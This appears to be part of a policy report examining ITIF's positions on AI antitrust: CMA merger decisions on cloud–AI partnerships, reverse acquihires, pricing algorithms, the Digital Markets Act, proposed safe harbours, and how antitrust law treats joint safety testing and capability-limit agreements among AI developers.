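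ITIF said Amazon's investment in Anthropic was "complementary to" its own work on AI. But the FTC's staff found that executives at one cloud company, which the report does not name, had agreed it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. All three cloud companies in the report kept developing their own models, so the partnership may have delayed or shrunk a competing project rather than ended it. Even that would reduce the dynamic competition the Schumpeter Project exists to defend.

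ITIF's claim about chips is better supported. It predicted that Amazon and Anthropic would improve Amazon's chips by working together, and a participant in at least one of the partnerships told the FTC that joint design had improved performance for the price. But joint chip design does not obviously require exclusivity or access to a partner's revenue figures. FTC staff could not tell whether developers could have obtained the money and compute without accepting the other terms. If they could have, a regulator might remove the harmful clauses and keep the benefits. Otherwise, the terms may be necessary to have a well-funded challenger at all.

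In July 2024 the heads of the FTC, the Justice Department's antitrust division, the CMA and the European Commission's competition department issued a joint statement on risks to competition in AI. Daniel Castro, a vice president of ITIF, called their concerns speculative. He also called their principle of interoperability, that different AI systems should work together, too vague. He accepted that anti-competitive behaviour by market leaders is a legitimate concern, but called the emphasis on scrutinising activities other than mergers "misguided and potentially harmful". Truth on the Market's *U.S. Antitrust Enforcers Should Reject AI Interventionism* (2024) made a similar case and predicted that the statement would reduce private investment in AI at the margin.

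Castro reasonably wanted regulators to act on evidence, but the contracts are confidential, and much of the evidence about them became public only through the compulsory inquiry that ITIF had opposed. ITIF also told the CMA that these deals were not mergers. If regulators had accepted both arguments, they would have had little chance of learning what the contracts contained.

### Five decisions in Britain

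The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it creates a relevant merger situation. This requires that two enterprises cease to be distinct and that the deal meet a test based on either the target's UK turnover or the companies' share of supply. If the deal is already complete, the CMA normally has four months to act.

Under British law, enterprises can cease to be distinct without a takeover. The CMA recognises three levels of control: full legal control, de facto control of a company's policy, and material influence over that policy. Material influence, the lowest level, is enough. ITIF argued in three filings that the companies were not under common control, but did not mention material influence in any of them. It therefore applied a stricter test than the law does.

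| Deal | CMA's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024: did not qualify for review | Microsoft lacked material influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024: qualified, then cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024: did not qualify | The deal failed the turnover and share-of-supply tests |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024: did not qualify | Google lacked material influence over Anthropic |
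| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025: did not qualify | Microsoft's influence had not become control |

ITIF's argument was strongest in the case of Mistral. ITIF's *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* pointed out that Microsoft had invested only €15 million, for a stake of less than 1 percent, and that Mistral offered its models through several clouds. The CMA also examined the companies' commercial agreements and, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, found them too minor to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. A larger contract could have led to a different result even with the same stake.

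The CMA's decision on Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave ITIF the outcome it wanted, but for a different reason. ITIF had argued that Amazon did not control Anthropic. The CMA based its decision on Anthropic's UK turnover, which did not exceed the £70 million threshold, so the decision is a poor guide to how it would treat a similar deal with a larger developer.

The Microsoft–OpenAI case took much longer. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page shows that the CMA invited comments in December 2023 and announced its decision 15 months later, one day after formally opening the inquiry. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes that the partnership changed materially while the CMA was studying it. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its 2019 investment. A new merger would have required Microsoft to move from material influence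 to de facto control, and the CMA found that it had not. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported the CMA's finding that Microsoft still had "a high level of material influence", in contrast to the independence ITIF claimed for other developers.

The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. She added that the Commission was still asking about the deal's exclusivity terms, which it could examine under other competition rules.

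In four of the five British cases, then, the CMA did not decide whether the deal harmed competition. A deal can fall outside merger law because the target is too small or the buyer gained its influence years ago, and neither fact shows how the deal affects rivals. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes the CMA's statement that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". For the same reason, critics cannot cite these cases as evidence of harm.

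Some critics blamed politics for the OpenAI decision. The British government had pressed regulators to support growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The timing makes political influence plausible, but the CMA had already decided in 2024 not to pursue the Mistral deal or either Anthropic deal, which suggests that the limits of merger law were a large part of the reason.

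All three of ITIF's filings also urged the CMA to leave the matter to other authorities, chiefly American ones. ITIF had criticised the main American inquiry four months earlier.

The partnerships soon became less exclusive. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI could use other clouds for new capacity if Microsoft declined to supply it, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal. OpenAI then agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. This supports ITIF's view that a successful developer can renegotiate. But the commitments between developers and cloud providers also grew. Under the October agreement OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of the restructured company. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Microsoft's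 cloud. Anthropic could then work with all three large cloud providers, each of which had a financial interest in it.

### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

Inflection was the only case in which the CMA assessed harm to competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the start-up's founders and most of its staff, and licensed its technology. Lawyers call this an acquihire, or a reverse acquihire when the buyer does not acquire the company itself. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* puts the number of employees at 70 and the licence fee at $620 million. Fridman (2026), in *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions*, cites a Reuters report of $650 million.

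ITIF's *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding Microsoft and Inflection* described Microsoft's non-exclusive licence from Inflection and its hiring of two founders and "several" staff as ordinary events. It said the firms remained distinct because Inflection still existed and planned to sell models to businesses. ITIF found it ironic that the CMA was questioning workers' freedom to move while the FTC was trying to ban noncompete clauses.

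The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, by contrast, found that part of Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft, even though Inflection survived as a company. Under British law, an enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, rather than a legal entity. The CMA found that Microsoft had hired almost the entire team and that the team, with access to Inflection's intellectual property, could carry on its plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough to transfer an enterprise even without other assets.

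ITIF's argument about workers' freedom also does not account for the payment that made the deal unusual. When an engineer changes jobs, the new employer does not normally pay the old one hundreds of millions of dollars. The CMA was reviewing the whole arrangement between the companies, and Inflection's staff could have left without that arrangement.

The CMA also had to show that the companies' share of supply was large enough. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and on that basis found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 percent of UK visits to chatbots. Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points.

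The CMA agreed with ITIF's conclusion about harm. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had struggled to add more. Competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat and could copy its features if consumers came to value them. But ITIF had called this emotional intelligence "a unique focus" that opened a new dimension of competition, while the CMA cleared the deal partly because it thought the focus mattered little. If ITIF had been right about Pi, Microsoft's hiring of nearly everyone who built it would have been more worrying.

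Every cloud company in the FTC's study made a deal of this kind in 2024. Amazon hired the head of Adept in June, and Google brought back the head of Character.ai in August. Meta also made such a deal in June 2025, paying $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hiring its chief executive and a few top researchers, as Haekens (2026) reports in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*. Scale AI cut 200 jobs the next month.

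American merger law does not fit such deals well. Torys (2026), a law firm, explains that the main statutes cover acquisitions of shares and assets, while these deals are mainly about hiring people. Companies must notify the agencies of mergers above a certain size, $133.9 million in 2026, but hiring a team does not automatically trigger that duty. The agencies can still investigate. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reported that Meador, the Republican commissioner, had warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notification. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), Ferguson, who wrote the 2025 dissent and was by then the FTC's chair, signalled in January 2026 that the agency was watching these deals more closely. ITIF had called them a sign of a competitive labour market.

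The Federation of American Scientists also argues that investors and selected staff take most of the gains from these deals while other employees are left behind, which makes it riskier to join a start-up. Unfair treatment of employees is not in itself an antitrust harm, but start-ups that cannot recruit will be weaker competitors to large firms. ITIF counters that investors will put less money into start-ups if regulators limit start-ups' freedom to change course or strike deals. Both effects are plausible, and they have opposite implications for whether to restrict these deals.

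Timing matters more here than in an ordinary merger because a court cannot order engineers back to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory it should not have bought. That is a good reason to ask for advance notice, as South Korea has proposed. Shin & Kim (2026) report that the head of the Korea Fair Trade Commission announced the plan in May 2026. The commission published a draft on 9 September and took comments, including ITIF's, until the end of the month.

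The journalist 김 (2026) reports in *'AI 인력 빼가기도 기업결합'…공정위, 신고요령 손질* that under the rule, an organised team and its knowledge could count as a business if they perform its core functions. A deal could require notification if key staff move and the buyer can then continue the start-up's work, whatever the contract is called. The draft also explains how to add up the price when the buyer spreads it over several agreements, such as a payment for releasing staff from a promise not to compete.

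This test partly answers ITIF's objection over Inflection that intervention would discourage firms from competing for talent. A company that recruits a few engineers does not normally take over their employer's business, so it would have nothing to report. The test will be difficult to apply to small start-ups, where three or four people may be the core of the company.

ITIF complains more broadly that the Korean regulator treats American companies unfairly. Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), in *South Korea’s Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, calculate that its average fine on American firms from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times its average fine on Korean ones. The ratio falls to three when they exclude cases about abuse of a dominant position. Neither ratio is enough to show bias, because Korean fines depend partly on a company's sales and the American firms are often very large.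 A fairer comparison would match American and Korean firms with similar sales and similar violations.

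## What antitrust rules does ITIF want for AI?

ITIF wants enforcers to apply existing antitrust law to AI case by case, without special rules for the industry. Coniglio argued for this approach before a House subcommittee in April 2025, comparing it with three others. ITIF does want more guidance on one subject, agreements between competitors, and has asked the American agencies for safe harbours, which are published rules under which conduct that meets stated conditions is presumed lawful.

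### Four approaches

People who favour more enforcement fear that AI will let the firms that move first stay ahead permanently, because a service may improve as more people use it and a large firm may serve each new customer more cheaply than a small one. Coniglio answered that AI could also make it cheaper to start a business, as cloud computing did, and that consumers benefit if large firms grow because AI cuts their costs and prices.

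Coniglio rejected, as a general rule, some people's view that AI changes so fast that the government hardly needs to enforce antitrust law. His reason was that people had learned over the past forty years to be wary of assuming that markets correct themselves. The court that ruled against Microsoft in 2001 had discussed a similar idea, that monopoly power may be short-lived in a fast-moving industry.

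A more radical idea is that AI could plan an economy so well that regulation would work better than markets. Coniglio compared this to Marx's belief that capitalism would give way to central planning, and argued that AI will make the economy faster and more complex, and therefore harder to plan.

That leaves existing law, which forbids collusion and the exclusion of rivals, and which courts have adapted to new industries since 1890. But an agency could bring twice as many cases without any new rule. So the practical disagreement is more about how much evidence an agency needs before it acts than about which approach to choose.

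Alvaro Bedoya, whom President Trump had removed from the FTC the month before, argued for early action at the same hearing. According to the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his main competition concern was that cloud companies' deals with AI developers could leave other start-ups short of compute. He also raised problems that antitrust law does not cover, such as employers recording workers to train their replacements, and asked for a workplace privacy law.

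Bedoya's example of successful early enforcement was the FTC's lawsuit to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for $40 billion. Nvidia gave up the deal, and on the morning of the hearing Arm was worth $114 billion. The case shows that existing law lets an agency stop a merger before any harm occurs. Arm's rise in value doesn't prove that blocking the deal helped innovation, since nobody knows how Arm would have done under Nvidia.

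Bedoya also described a problem with relying on case-by-case enforcement. The FTC had just suspended a case about insulin prices for at least 105 days because two commissioners had recused themselves and the president had removed the only two who could hear it. Existing law may be as adaptable as Coniglio says, but it needs a working agency to apply it.

### Pricing algorithms

ITIF supports enforcement against collusion, including through software. But the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and pricing programs may keep prices high without one. The Biden administration argued that competitors automatically break the law if they knowingly pool private pricing data in a shared algorithm and expect one another to rely on it.

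ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, filed in May 2026, rejected that view and cited two court decisions. The court in a case about the rental software RealPage declined to infer an automatically illegal agreement, partly because landlords departed from the recommended rent as much as 10 to 20 percent of the time. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that firms do not form an agreement just by independently using the same algorithm.

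ITIF wants the FTC to use Section 5 of the FTC Act against invitations to collude and practices that make coordination easier. The FTC would need evidence such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. That would close only part of the gap, because a landlord can usually give an ordinary business reason for buying software that raises revenue.

### Rules for large platforms

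The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance instead of relying on case-by-case enforcement. The European Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", mainly by revenue and number of users, and the law gives them a list of duties and prohibitions. The Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper dominates a market or that a forbidden practice has hurt anyone. The DMA covers services including search, cloud computing and virtual assistants, so it can apply to parts of the AI stack.

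Coniglio told the subcommittee that the DMA was harming American companies and that Europe had intended this. In June 2026, ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding Review of the Mergers Regulation* added that over 90 percent of the designated services are American. This share is weak evidence of discrimination, because most of the world's largest platforms are American and the Commission has also designated TikTok's Chinese owner.

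Coniglio also argued that Europe had protected small competitors, missed the digital revolution and seen its share of global wealth fall by almost half, but conceded that antitrust was only part of the reason. The DMA cannot have contributed, since the EU adopted it in 2022, long after American firms had taken the lead.

ITIF opposes a similar US bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA). According to Reason's *A new bipartisan bill promises innovation and choice it will deliver neither* (2026), the bill would restrict practices such as a platform favouring its own products or using its business customers' private data to compete with them. Under the Sherman Act, a plaintiff normally has to prove market power and harm to competition, and then that the harm outweighs any benefit. Reason objects that AICOA drops key parts of this test.

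The rule on customers' data would clearly be useful in AI. If AICOA covered the cloud company that planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, an enforcer might be able to stop the plan without a long trial over market power. The rule against favouring a platform's own products is riskier, because it could also apply to a search engine that answers questions itself, a feature many users like.

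### What would ITIF accept as evidence of harm?

ITIF's June 2026 comments give its most detailed answer. They concern the Commission's draft guidelines for reviewing mergers.

| Possible harm from a merger | Should it count? | ITIF's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close competitors stop competing | Yes | The merger can create market power |
| Competing research programmes combine | Yes | This can harm rivalry that already exists |
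| Rivals lose access to a supplier or to customers | Yes | Competition law can do little about it afterwards |
| The remaining firms coordinate without an agreement | Yes | It is hard to police afterwards |
| Less competition over future products | No | Too speculative |
| A dominant firm buys a complementary product to entrench itself | No | Enforcers can act later against tying and bundling |
| The merged firm sees rivals' confidential information | No | Enforcers can act later if it harms competition |

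This would allow early action against some important AI deals. If two leading developers tried to merge, the Commission could consider the lost competition between their research programmes before either had released its next model. It could also stop a purchase that cut rivals off from chips, which was the FTC's concern about Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm.

ITIF is much more permissive about the number of competitors. Regulators often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and under the Commission's draft, a market above that level is highly concentrated. ITIF says this makes six-to-five mergers the borderline cases. It wants the borderline to be three-to-two mergers and cites the inverted-U in support. However, the best-known study of that curve did not test how many firms an industry needs.

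In March 2026, White House official Ryan Baasch counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there were exactly five, two mergers could reduce them to three before a deal reached ITIF's borderline. The Commission could still challenge either merger, but it would need other evidence, such as proof that the merging firms were especially close rivals.

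ITIF also wants the Commission to focus on short-term effects. It argues that distant effects are uncertain and that enforcers should compare harms and benefits over the same period. This conflicts with the Project's founding argument that consumers may have to accept higher prices today for better products later, since an enforcer who looks only at the short term may miss those later improvements.

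Some of ITIF's requests would also make harm harder to prove than benefit. ITIF thinks quantitative evidence of harm should generally carry more weight than qualitative evidence, but that companies generally shouldn't have to quantify a merger's benefits. It wants the Commission to recognise that disruptive innovations from outside a market can limit the merged firm's power. Yet it calls harm in future product markets "inherently speculative", so a product that doesn't exist yet could help a merger's case more easily than hurt it.

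In its comments, ITIF also asks the Commission to look for failed attempts to enter a market before concluding that entry is difficult. But investors are unlikely to fund an attempt they expect to fail, so a market that is very hard to enter may have few failed attempts.

### Google and the problem of timing

The Google search case shows how long proof of harm can take. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini.

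ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google and became a serious alternative to search before the court had ordered any remedy. That supports Coniglio's confidence in dynamic competition. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, made a similar point at the House hearing, saying that the government had abandoned its case against IBM after 13 years and that innovation had made the Microsoft case largely moot.

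But the slowness of litigation is also a reason not to rely on it alone. A start-up that cannot reach customers for five years will probably close before the judgment. Mehta could extend the remedy to Gemini at an early stage because the government had already proved its case about search, but an agency worried about a new AI company would have to start from the beginning.

In October 2026 ITIF urged policymakers not to intervene over the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. It argued that protecting businesses from technological change is different from promoting competition. Chegg, which sells study help, and PMC, which owns Rolling Stone, had sued Google over the summaries, and a federal court dismissed both suits.

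ITIF is right about users who prefer reading a summary to visiting Chegg's website. But the companies also complained that websites had to let Google use their content in summaries if they wanted to appear in its search results. A search monopolist might be able to impose that condition even if its summaries were no better than a competitor's. ITIF's distinction does not address this complaint, which is about market power.

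### Safe harbours and joint safety tests

The American agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. In its May 2026 comments, ITIF asked for three safe harbours:

- **Small market share:** the participants together have no more than 20 percent of any market the agreement affects.
- **Joint research:** the project stops short of creating a monopoly or duopoly in research. The 2000 guidelines were stricter and required at least three other independent research efforts that could take its place.
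- **Information sharing:** a third party collects the data, which is more than three months old. At least five firms contribute to each statistic, none accounts for more than 25 percent of it, and no participant can identify another's data.

The 20 percent rule would apply only to agreements that courts weigh case by case, so it would not protect price-fixing.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cited an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit such work on unreleased models. That would be a serious loss, because testing before release can catch dangerous behaviour before it causes harm.

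If the two developers have 30 and 25 percent of the market, their combined share of 55 percent is far too high for the first safe harbour. The rule on information sharing would not cover them either, because there are only two firms and the results concern current, identifiable products. Hiring an outside evaluator would satisfy only one of that rule's conditions. The rule on joint research could still cover them, depending on how many developers have comparable research efforts.

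| Comparable developers, including the pair | 2000 guidelines | ITIF's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Covered | Covered |
| Four | Not covered | Covered |
| Three | Not covered | Not covered |

If there are five rivals, as Baasch counts, the tests would qualify under either rule. But if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough to count as rivals, a joint project by two of them leaves one independent rival, and neither rule applies. The developers could argue that the relevant field is safety research, where universities and independent evaluators also work, which would make it easier to qualify.

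The tests could still be legal without a safe harbour. A court would weigh their benefits against the risk that the developers learn each other's plans, so it would help if the developers shared results only with safety staff and didn't discuss prices or release dates.

### Common safety standards

On 2 October 2026, ITIF argued that developing common AI safety standards is not inherently anticompetitive, and that antitrust law should let companies compete vigorously while cooperating to prevent serious risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) made a similar case in May, asking the agencies for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, another free-market group, asked for guidance on standards and safety testing.

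Developers that cooperate on AI safety do face legal risk. Kitson (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. On 18 September, a plaintiff sued all three and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow AI development, in a case called *Buist v. Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* why developers might need to cooperate. Commercial pressure can start a race in which each cuts corners on safety because the others do. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) reports that three researchers reached a similar conclusion by modeling firms racing to develop advanced AI. This risk complicates ITIF's broader theory, which treats faster innovation as the main benefit of competition.

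Critics worry that leading developers will write the standards to suit themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Even well-meant standards could protect established firms, because fixed compliance costs burden small firms most.

*'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크* (정승필, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured common standards, while Meta and Nvidia opposed uniform rules. ITIF had donors on both sides in mid-2026 (Anthropic and Google's parent company on one, Meta and Nvidia on the other), so a simple wish to please donors cannot explain its position here.

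Government supervision could reduce the danger of self-serving standards. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) points to FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator, as a model. The government oversees FINRA, so brokerages do not have final say over their own rules. Khan prefers to rely on existing law after a dangerous product appears, which is close to Coniglio's approach to competition. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp disagrees with Khan in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), arguing that if enforcement after the fact were enough, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for things like building materials.

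### An agreement to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement is harder to reconcile with antitrust law than joint testing is, because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products may be.

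None of ITIF's proposed safe harbours fits such an agreement. The leading developers' combined market share would almost certainly exceed 20 percent, and the rule on joint research does not protect companies that agree to hold research back. OpenAI also suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Sharing that figure for unreleased models would reveal to competitors how advanced those models were.

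Much would depend on who decides when a developer may pass a limit. If an independent body let each developer proceed as soon as its own safeguards were ready, developers would still compete, partly by building better safeguards. If everyone had to wait for the slowest, a developer would gain much less by being first. Under Schumpeter's theory, that would be a serious harm because it weakens the reward for innovation. The limits would also bind the leaders first, so slower developers could catch up, and the number of close competitors might rise even as progress slowed.

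The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about almost the same problem two weeks before OpenAI's proposal. The question was how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

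One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would face the same objection if their only defence was that slower competition is safer.

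Congress could avoid that problem by setting the limits itself, since developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with one another. But AI companies would then have to follow a rule set in advance, and ITIF opposes such rules in competition policy.
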